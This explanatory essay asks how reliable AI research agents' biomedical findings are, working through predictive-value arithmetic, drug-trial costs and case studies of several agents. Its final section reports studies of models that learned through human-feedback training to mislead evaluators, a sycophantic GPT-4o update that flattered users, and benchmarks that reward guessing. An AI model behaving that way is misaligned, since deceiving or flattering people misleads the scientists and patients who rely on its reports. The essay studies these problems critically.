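In 2005, John Ioannidis published an essay called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. His argument starts from a simple formula for the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true. It has three inputs:

- Power is the chance that a test gives a positive result when the hypothesis is true.
- Alpha (α) is the chance that it gives a positive result when the hypothesis is false.
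- R is the pre-study odds, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test.

For every false hypothesis there are R true ones. The true ones produce power × R positive results and the false one produces α, so:

Positive predictive value = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

More than half of positive results are true only if power × R is larger than the significance threshold α, where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses tested. With the common values of 0.8 for power and 0.05 for α, that requires more than one true hypothesis for every 16 false ones.

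Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs to see whether they slow liver scarring, and 10 of them do. Eight of those 10 pass the test, but at the standard 5% threshold, about 50 of the 990 useless drugs also pass. Only 8 of the 58 positive results, or 14%, are true, even though the laboratory made no mistakes. If smaller experiments reduce the test's power from 0.8 to 0.2, only two of the effective drugs pass, and the share of positive results that are true falls to 4%.

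A second test removes most of the false positives if its errors are independent of the first test's. But suppose half of the false positives come from a flaw in the method. For example, some drugs might react with the dye the laboratory uses to measure collagen and lower the reading without lowering the collagen. A second laboratory using the same dye will get the same wrong answer. About 25 drugs then pass again because of the dye, and about one of the other 25 passes by chance.

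| | Real drugs remaining | Useless drugs remaining | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After a second, independent test | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After a second test with the same flaw | 6.4 | 26 | 20% |

Repeating the flawed test a third time would lower the share to 17%, because real drugs occasionally fail by chance while the drugs that react with the dye always pass. A third test that measures collagen differently would raise the share to about 80%. This is why nine case-control studies of beta-carotene could agree and all be misleading. When a research agent reports that several studies support its hypothesis, whether they could share a flaw matters more than how many there are.

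Ioannidis added a term for bias to the formula and estimated the formula's inputs for different kinds of research. He concluded that when a large, well-run randomised trial tests a hypothesis with even odds of being true, a positive result is correct about 85% of the time, but that most findings in exploratory fields are false. Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected in 2007 that he had assumed the amounts of bias behind this conclusion rather than measured them. They added that the formula treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.049. They agreed that many published findings are less certain than they look.

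In 2014, Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek analysed thousands of p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false. Ioannidis replied that the sample was biased because authors choose which p-values to put in an abstract.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the inputs, which differ greatly between a trial of a promising drug and a search through thousands of genes. The formula also treats each hypothesis as either true or false, whereas many of the cancer effects were smaller than first reported and not necessarily absent. It is still useful for research agents because it shows that trusting an agent's positive results requires knowing what share of the hypotheses it tests are true.

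### What each stage of evidence costs

Most treatments that work in animals never become treatments for people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, found that 20% of 1,257 rodent studies led to a human trial of any kind. Only 3 of the 83 drugs won a first approval for the use tested in animals. Sometimes the animal result was itself unreliable. Errington and colleagues recount that one institute retested more than 100 drugs in a mouse model of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, after earlier work had reported that they slowed the disease. None worked, and eight had already failed in trials with thousands of patients.

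Drugs tested in people go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small group, Phase II gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 47% of drugs in Phase I passed in the decade to 2023, as did 28% of those in Phase II and 55% of those in Phase III. Regulators approved 92% of the drugs submitted to them. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, or about one approved drug for every 15 that enter trials.

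*Six decades of evidence* puts the failure rate at between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s and attributes about 77% of the reported failures to biology. The article is a reply to a critic, Groenen, who attributes more of the failures to companies' decisions about how to develop and test their drugs. If Groenen is right, a failed trial is weaker evidence against the underlying hypothesis, because the dose or the choice of patients may have been wrong.

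The best-known estimate of costs by phase is from a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, based on confidential data from ten drug companies. It put the average cost per drug entering each phase at $25 million for Phase I, $59 million for Phase II and $255 million for Phase III, in 2013 dollars. At Norstella's success rates, companies need about 15 drugs in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III to get one approval, at a total cost of roughly $1.3 billion. About $340 million of that is spent on the successful drug, and the other 74% or so on drugs that fail. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review, puts the share spent on failures at about 75% of a total of more than $1–2 billion per drug. A single trial can cost much less than these averages. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting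 a new drug's approval cost $19 million.

Money can buy more laboratory work more easily than it can shorten the time drug development takes. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) puts the time from idea to launch at about 14 years, of which 8 to 10 come after the first test in people. The clinical part is getting longer. It reached a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), and enrolling the patients for one trial took a median of more than 16 months, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months.

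| Evidence stage | Approximate cost | Approximate time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in data | Computing and staff time | Hours to days | Running the analysis, if the data already exist |
| Cell or animal test | $2,100 per replication in Brazil, $53,000 per experiment in the cancer project | Weeks for cells, months or longer for animals | Growing cells, breeding animals, waiting for disease, repeating failed experiments |
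| Human trials | $25 million, $59 million and $255 million per drug in Phases I, II and III | About 10 years in all | Enrolling and following patients, gaps between trials |
| Patient outcome | Depends on the number of patients and length of follow-up | Often years (five to eight in the Finnish beta-carotene trial) | Waiting for enough deaths or serious illness to compare groups |

The costs at the second stage are averages across cell and animal experiments, and animal work usually costs more than cell work. Even so, a human trial costs hundreds or thousands of times as much as a laboratory test. A false lead caught in the laboratory wastes tens of thousands of dollars, whereas one that reaches Phase III wastes hundreds of millions and exposes patients to a drug that does not help them.

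### What happens when agents multiply hypotheses

The formula for the positive predictive value does not include the number of hypotheses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 drugs for liver scarring instead of 1,000, and 1% of them still work. If a laboratory could test them all, 14% of its positive results would still be true. It would find 80 working drugs instead of 8, but would have to follow up about 575 positive results instead of 58.

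The share of positives that are true changes if the agent changes the pre-study odds. If the extra 9,000 ideas are weaker and include only 10 more working drugs, 3% of the positives are true. An agent that chooses well might instead propose 1,000 drugs of which 100 work. Then 80 working drugs and 45 useless ones pass, and 64% of the positives are true. These figures also assume that the agent reports every analysis. If it tries five independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports only the best, a false hypothesis has a 23% chance of passing instead of 5%. With 10 working drugs among 1,000, at most about 4% of the positives are then true.

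Using agents could make findings either more or less likely to hold up. An agent can read far more papers than a person and rule out ideas that conflict with an obscure one. But its ideas depend on a literature in which many findings don't hold up. If a proposal needs three published findings to be true, and each independently has a 40% chance, the chance that all three are true is only about 6%. The proposal may still look better supported than a simpler one because it has more references.

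Drug trials offer some early evidence, though most of it concerns AI tools in general, not research agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, cites an analysis in which molecules from companies built around AI passed Phase I about 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average. In Phase II the rate fell to about 40%, which the review describes as close to normal. The sample was small. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a similar pattern at small drug companies. Of their programmes that used AI, 75% passed Phase I, far more than comparable programmes without it, but the two groups did about equally well in Phase II.

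Phase I depends mostly on whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and Phase II on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI therefore seems to have improved the design of molecules, but not yet the odds that the biological idea is right. Most of the programmes in Roland's comparison used AI to design a drug, usually for a known target, so they are a weak test of agents that propose new targets. Roland fairly points out, in AI's favour, that if AI were only getting poor drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and they didn't.

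So far the gain has come in Phase I, where it saves the least money. In the cost calculation above, raising the Phase I success rate from 47% to 75% would reduce spending per approved drug by about 11%. Raising Phase II success from 28% to 40%, a much smaller step, would reduce it by about 18%, because fewer drugs would have to go through both Phase I and Phase II. An agent that could tell good targets from bad ones would be worth more than one that only designed better molecules for existing targets.

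### Choosing what to test on a fixed budget

A laboratory with $530,000 can afford ten tests at the cancer project's cost of $53,000 each. Suppose an agent gives the laboratory 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and the laboratory can't tell which. If it tests ten at random, on average one will be true, and the tests will produce 0.8 true positives and 0.45 false positives.

The laboratory could instead screen all 100 first with a quick test at $2,000 each, even if that test is much less accurate. Suppose 70% of true hypotheses pass the screen and 20% of false ones do. For $200,000, the laboratory narrows the list to 25, of which seven are true. It can then afford six full tests, which should confirm about 1.3 true hypotheses and 0.2 false ones. That is over 60% more true hypotheses for about the same money, and the positives are more reliable. The plan fails if the screen can't separate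 true hypotheses from false ones. The laboratory would then waste $200,000 and confirm only about 0.5 true hypotheses with its six full tests. An agent's own ranking is a very cheap screen, but it too must separate true hypotheses from false ones to be useful.

When a candidate has to pass several tests, their order also affects the cost. If half of candidates fail a $10,000 cell test and 60% fail a $60,000 animal test, starting with the cell test costs an average of $40,000 per candidate, because only half go on to the animal test. Starting with the animal test costs an average of $64,000. The general rule is to divide each test's cost by the chance that a candidate fails it, and to run the test with the lowest result first. The rule counts every failure as a correct rejection, so a laboratory should not use it to justify a cheap test that rejects many good drugs. For example, a drug that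 the liver has to convert into its active form might do nothing in a simple cell culture and still work in a patient.

However likely a hypothesis is to be true, it is worth testing first only if the result will affect what someone does next. If a laboratory plans to spend $1 million on a finding that has a 60% chance of being false, a $53,000 replication with the usual error rates saves it an expected $570,000 of wasted work. If the finding is true, though, there is a one-in-five chance that the replication will lead the laboratory to drop it. The same replication is worth little if nobody plans to build on the finding. Errington and colleagues make this argument for science as a whole. Only a small part of the literature attracts much investment, so a modest amount of replication focused on that part could do a lot of good.

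All of these calculations need an estimate of the agent's pre-study odds, and a laboratory that tests only the agent's top candidates will never learn whether the ranking is any good. In a comment on Blekhman in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a reader suggests adding two or three lower-ranked candidates every time the laboratory tests the top ones. If the top candidates succeed more often over many rounds, the ranking contains information about biology. If they don't, the laboratory might as well choose at random and save the cost of ranking. The lower-ranked candidates take up places that more promising ones could have had, and with success rates of a few per cent the laboratory would need hundreds of tests to see a difference. The method is more practical for cell tests than for animal tests, and hardly possible in human trials.

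### What automated laboratories can speed up

Some laboratories now let AI systems control experiments as well as propose them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers connected language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery. According to the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), they gave the system information about the genes and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. The system identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and used them to refine its hypotheses. People still set the research priorities, interpret the wider significance and oversee the ethics. Ross King, the study's senior author, expects such systems to take over routine cycles of hypothesis and experiment but not to replace scientists for now.

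Yeast suits automated testing unusually well. It can double in about an hour and a half, grows in small wells that a robot can fill, and doesn't require the ethical approval that experiments on animals or patients do. Robots are also good at testing thousands of chemicals on human cells with one standard measurement. In both cases, much of the cost of a test is the labor of measuring out liquids and recording results, and automation can remove most of that labor.

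Automation might also make results more repeatable. The Brazilian laboratories often broke their own protocols, and none of the 193 cancer experiments came with complete instructions. A robot follows the same steps every time and can record each one, so another laboratory could repeat the experiment without asking the original team for details. But a robot can also repeat a mistake. If it uses a dye that reacts with the drug, it will get the same false result on every run, so repeating the run doesn't independently test the finding. An independent test has to use a different method, preferably in a different laboratory.

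Robots can run many experiments side by side, but they can't speed up the biology. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide. Blekhman notes that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some disease models give no useful result until the animals have aged. A toxic chemical can scar a mouse's liver within weeks, but the resulting disease is less like the one that develops slowly in patients.

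Blekhman uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show that speeding up one part of a long process saves little time overall. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. Even if agents and automated laboratories reduced all the work before the first human trial to a single day, a drug that now takes 14 years would still take 8 to 10.

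Some of the remaining delay is institutional rather than biological, and laboratories can reduce it. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company gained much of its speed by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. A one-day experiment in mice can show whether a drug reaches the liver or causes immediate harm, but not whether it prevents scarring that takes months to form.

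## How well have AI-generated biomedical findings held up?

Laboratories have tested some of the hypotheses that research agents proposed, nearly always in cells. Google and FutureHouse both published such tests in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, and other groups have tried agents on existing data or on designing new proteins. Many of the findings held up, but the agents' developers or their collaborators did most of the checking.

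### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Google's team asked Co-Scientist which approved drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. Oncologists picked five of the 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and the team tested them on leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues report that three reduced the cells' survival. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked at very low doses in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, while a line of non-leukaemic blood cells tolerated much more of it.

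However, doctors had already tried binimetinib on its own in a Phase II trial, and it did little for leukaemia patients whose cancer had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, because it might make their chemotherapy work better. But in a separate analysis it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs. Gottweis and colleagues count that recommendation as a success, although these patients closely resemble the ones in the disappointing trial.

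The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of the leukaemia line KG-1a at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of the non-leukaemic cells took 180 nanomolar. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) presents this 18-fold gap as evidence that KIRA6 is selective for leukaemia cells. But the other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. A dose high enough to halve growth in all four lines would therefore cut the growth of the non-leukaemic cells by more than half.

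The result also doesn't show whether Co-Scientist's explanation is correct. Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6 because the compound blocks IRE1α, an enzyme that helps cells cope with stress. But Mahameed and colleagues had found in 2019 that KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a protein that some leukaemias depend on, so the cells could have died for either reason.

Three out of five is hard to judge without knowing how often other drugs would pass the same test, since many compounds kill cells in a dish at a high enough dose. A fair comparison would also test five drugs that an oncologist chose without Co-Scientist and five drawn at random from the 2,300 approved drugs on its list. The people running the test should not know how each drug was chosen.

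### Scarring in liver tissue

The liver study did compare Co-Scientist's choices with a human's, though on a tiny scale. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how the chemical changes that switch genes on and off contribute to scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist who co-led the study, chose two other targets from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, but drugs against Peltz's two did not.

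This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better. If two of the five targets work, a random choice of three will include both of them 30% of the time. Peltz's choices may also have been better than they looked in the organoids. Drugs against one of his targets, EZH2, had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models, so either the mice or the organoids may be a poor guide to the drugs' effects in people.

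One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer drug, which would make a trial in liver patients easier to start. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it reduced scarring in rodents. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis and that the result was not new. Because of the earlier evidence, Co-Scientist's hypothesis had better pre-study odds than a wholly new idea would have had, though this makes vorinostat no less useful to patients.

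The organoids were also an easier test for the drugs than patients would be. The team added each drug together with the protein that triggers scarring, so the experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scars from forming, but most patients who need treatment have had scars for years. The organoids lack immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases.

### A hypothesis about bacteria

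José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They found that the same cf-PICIs reach many species by attaching to the tails of different phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria the cf-PICI can enter. Before publishing this, they asked the AI system Co-Scientist how the same cf-PICIs reach so many species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the mechanism they had found.

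This was a good test in one respect, because the researchers already had the answer from experiments and Co-Scientist could not have found it in print. People disagree about how much of the answer Co-Scientist had to work out. The same group had published a paper in 2023 reporting that cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread, and according to *New Scientist*, the researchers gave Co-Scientist that paper. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails could come from phages outside the cell, including those that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

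That last step looks small, but the Imperial researchers had at first missed it because they assumed that the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell, so Co-Scientist deserves some credit. Still, this was a single question, and the people who asked it knew that it had a good answer.

### Robin's eye drug

For dry macular degeneration, Robin settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. In follow-up tests, cells from the layer that supports the retina took up 1.89 times as much debris with ripasudil as with the plain solvent, Clinical Laboratory International reports. A second compound, KL001, also worked, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells. ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats, was about three times as active, and geneticists had already linked it to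 the disease.

Human analysts who worked through the same raw data agreed with Robin's conclusions. This tests whether the conclusions fit the data, but it would not catch a problem with the experiment itself. Ghareeb and colleagues also confirmed the effect in retinal cells taken directly from human tissue, which resemble the cells in a patient's eye more closely than a long-established cell line does. Both checks came from FutureHouse's own study, and the effect could easily be smaller elsewhere. If it shrank by 85%, as the median effect did in the cancer replication project, ripasudil would raise uptake by about 13% instead of 89%.

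Uptake is a surrogate for preserving patients' sight. Slow clearance of debris may contribute to the disease or result from it, and the cell test cannot distinguish between the two. The developers say the treatment needs preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a *Nature* commentary on both agents, pointed out that their successful hypotheses mostly recombine known facts. New uses for familiar drugs are still valuable for treating patients. But the reliance on known facts limits what the results can show about riskier ideas, for which the literature offers less guidance.

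### When the finding is a pattern in data

OpenScientist, an open-source agent from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and other institutions, usually costs less than $10 per run. It analyses data that scientists have already collected, so its findings belong to the first evidence stage, and the main check is whether a competent person would reach the same result.

In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave the AI agent of that name blood tests and brain scans from 325 people in an Alzheimer's study. The agent took ten runs to identify the same blood marker of amyloid as an independent human analysis. At first it read empty spreadsheet cells as zeros, so people without a brain scan counted as free of amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and replaced the study's threshold with one from the literature. The researchers found these mistakes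 by auditing each run, then rewrote the instructions and cleaned the data. They knew the study well and had the human analysis to compare with. A scientist with a new question would find it harder to tell when the errors had stopped.

On another task, OpenScientist used proteins in the blood to predict how long people would live. Given two people it had not trained on, its model correctly identified the one who would die sooner about 80% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that used only age and sex. OpenScientist's model ranked third against published models on the same data. The result is convincing because the test compared the predictions with actual deaths, which the agent could not influence.

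In a study of brain cells with and without tangles of tau protein, an expert recalculated the differences in gene activity that OpenScientist had reported and got almost exactly the same numbers. OpenScientist's biological explanation was less well supported, because it relied partly on a gene that was only about 1% less active in the cells with tangles. That difference was statistically significant, but the analysis treated cells from eight donors as independent observations. Cells from the same brain resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes trivial differences look more certain than they are.

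In the most revealing test, the researchers gave OpenScientist four of its own hypotheses about multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, and data on 162 tissue samples from an outside source. As a null model, they also gave it a copy of the data with the disease-stage labels shuffled, which removed any true link between genes and stage. They didn't tell it about the shuffling. OpenScientist found 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data. It flagged a problem with the shuffled data but suggested that the cause was how the data had been processed.

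Roberts and colleagues report in their results that the real data supported three hypotheses and the shuffled data supported none of them, but write in their discussion that some hypotheses kept statistical support after shuffling. The final version, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously describes the signal in the shuffled data as attenuated.

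OpenScientist rejected its fourth hypothesis, about which disease stage brings the largest change in gene activity. It found that the largest change came earlier than it had predicted, in both the real and the shuffled data. The preprint treats this agreement as a replication and a biological insight, but shuffled data cannot replicate a biological finding. A pattern that also appears after shuffling could have another cause in the real data too, such as the number of samples at each stage.

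The November 2026 version in *Nature Medicine* adds a better-designed comparison. The researchers decided in advance how to analyze a set of protein measurements, and OpenScientist and human analysts then reached matching results without seeing each other's work.

### Why interpretation did worst for Kosmos

Kosmos, an agent from the FutureHouse spinout Edison Scientific, can read about 1,500 papers and write tens of thousands of lines of code in one run. When its developers introduced it in November 2025, they reported that independent scientists had judged 102 statements from three of its reports.

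| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations were the weakest category, but they had little effect on the overall figure of 79.4% because they made up only 19 of the statements. That is also too few to estimate their accuracy precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers chose the reports, though researchers outside the company have since audited Kosmos in radiation biology.

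Part of the gap arises because an interpretation usually rests on several other statements, any of which could be wrong. If an interpretation combines a data result with a claim from the literature, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 70% of the time. Kosmos's interpretations were right less often than that, so it probably also made mistakes in the reasoning that connected the statements.

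An agent also gets less feedback on its interpretation while it works. Broken code often crashes, and the agent can reread a paper it cites, but it gets no comparable signal when it mistakes a correlation for a cause. Kosmos's developers acknowledge that it sometimes pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, much as OpenScientist did with its 1% difference. Such errors matter a great deal in biomedicine because a company choosing a drug target acts on the interpretation and assumes the calculations are correct.

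### Protein binders

Protein design is unusual in that agents get a clear answer within weeks. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, as many antibody drugs do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets, using publicly available design software in sessions of 24 or 48 hours with almost no human guidance. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical.

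One of the testing companies, Adaptyv, measured each protein's binding in duplicate at five concentrations, without knowing which model had designed it. Adaptyv had earlier run public competitions on some of the same targets. For a small protein called RBX1, 40% of the designs from Claude's best session type bound, against 3.7% of the competition entries. But the human competitors didn't have the same resources or tools as Claude, whose longer sessions could each use up to 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips. Adaptyv sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from enthusiasm about it, but the two companies are releasing the sequences and measurements for others to check.

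The main strength of the campaign is that Anthropic reported the failures, so the 27% is a real success rate for these targets. Anthropic reported that 966 designs did not bind, that none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein worked, and that the companies set aside a sixteenth target because its measurements were unreliable. It also reported that the stronger model failed on TNFα, an important target in inflammation, while the weaker one succeeded, for reasons that Anthropic cannot explain.

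OpenAI announced its own results in November 2026 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, though specialised models helped with the sequences and choosing candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* report. Since the two companies used different targets and methods, their percentages do not show whose models are better.

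A protein that binds to its target may still do nothing useful. It can attach to a part of the target that plays no role in disease, or activate a target it should block. It may also stick to other proteins, break down in the blood or never reach the right tissue. According to Adaptyv, the remaining steps are to put the protein into a stable form that manufacturers can produce, then show that it works in cells, in more realistic tissue and finally in living bodies.

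Even a molecule that binds well to a well-understood target can do harm. Drugs that block TNFα help many people with rheumatoid arthritis, and their binding measurements would be the same if they were used for multiple sclerosis. But when researchers in the 1990s gave one such drug, lenercept, to people with multiple sclerosis, those patients had more relapses than patients on placebo.

### What the successes leave out

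Across Co-Scientist's leukaemia and liver tests of single drugs and targets, six of 11 candidates worked. Experts had chosen all 11 from the agent's proposals, so the success rate reflects both the agent's work and theirs. Measuring how much each contributed would require also testing some of the candidates that the experts rejected. AACR's *Eye on AI* notes that experts' judgement also determined which of Robin's hypotheses were tested in the laboratory.

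Publication also skews the record towards successes, because a team whose agent proposed five useless drugs is unlikely to write a paper about it. Suppose that 20 teams each test five drugs, and that one drug in five kills the cells, however the drugs are chosen. There is then a 70% chance that at least one team will see three or more successes. If only that team publishes, its agent will seem to be good at finding drugs. Nobody knows how many teams have tried, so this calculation only illustrates why a single good score is weak evidence.

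More unconfirmed hypotheses are coming. *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI and its partners ran agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells to find leads for further research. If laboratories test a few dozen of these leads and publish only the three best, readers will learn very little about the rest.

The evidence so far shows that agents can propose hypotheses that survive a first test in cells, and can carry out demanding analyses when someone who knows the data checks their work. But it gives no reliable estimate of how often their hypotheses are true, and no good reason to think they choose hypotheses better than experts do. Zitnik and colleagues, who are optimistic about such systems, describe the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

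### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to discover, has gone much further. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills many patients within three to five years of diagnosis. Software from Insilico Medicine picked out the target, a protein called TNIK, and generative models helped to design the molecule. This work began around 2019, before today's research agents existed, and scientists directed it throughout, so it is evidence about AI as a tool for drug discovery more than about agents that work alone.

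In 2025, Xu and colleagues published the first results from a trial in patients in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. They mainly assessed safety, but also measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

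The gain is encouraging, but it comes from a small group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 millilitres. Lung capacity is also a surrogate endpoint, and an earlier drug for the same disease shows why 12 weeks of data are not enough. In a trial with 23 patients, those on ziritaxestat kept their lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 87 millilitres. Maher and colleagues reported in 2023 that in two later Phase III trials with about 1,300 patients, the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity, and more patients died on it than on placebo.

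Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken ten or eleven years rather than the usual 14.

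## What pushes AI agents and their makers to overclaim?

Most of the favourable results for research agents come from the organisations that built them, which is a reason to look for overclaiming. Overclaiming means presenting a conclusion as stronger or more novel than the evidence allows, and it can happen without anyone lying. An agent can overclaim because of how its developers trained it, what it has read or what a user asked for. A company can overclaim because a discovery helps advertise its product.

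### Training that rewards convincing answers

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. This makes language models much more useful, but it rewards answers that people think are right. When people can't check the answers, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a correct one.

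Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training just described. They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. The training did not make the models better at these tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

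The same thing has happened in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. In an earlier trial, a small group of users had seemed to like the update.

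This evidence comes from reading tests, software and everyday chat. Biomedical hypotheses are harder to check than any of these, so the effect is probably at least as strong there, but that is an inference. The closest evidence from medicine is about summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, asked ten models to summarise scientific papers, including some from leading medical journals. The models often turned a result about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. The odds of such overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Developers have since replaced those models, and the study can't show whether human feedback caused the problem, because the models may have learned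 to do this from their training texts.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Tests of AI models can also reward false confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than one that answers "I don't know". OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, gave an example from a test of short factual questions, in which its older model o4-mini ranks above a newer one if only right answers count. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

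Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a test deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher than *t*. To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a test would deduct three points for each error.

Models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models short factual questions from several fields, including health. It then takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of, for example, saying it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm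 ran these models at different effort settings, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is too large for the settings to explain.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how many questions it can answer correctly, as well as on these rates. Suppose one model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, and declines to answer the others. About 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model that can answer only 45 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest is wrong in about 5% of the answers it gives. A scientist who can't check each answer may be better off with the second model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. The test also covers only facts that people already know. An agent that proposes a new cause of disease goes beyond known facts, and a model that declines to answer factual questions it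 would get wrong may still be overconfident about a hypothesis.

### A literature with few failures

Scientists and journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what journals published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. Someone who read only the journals would conclude that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when by the FDA's judgment 51% had.

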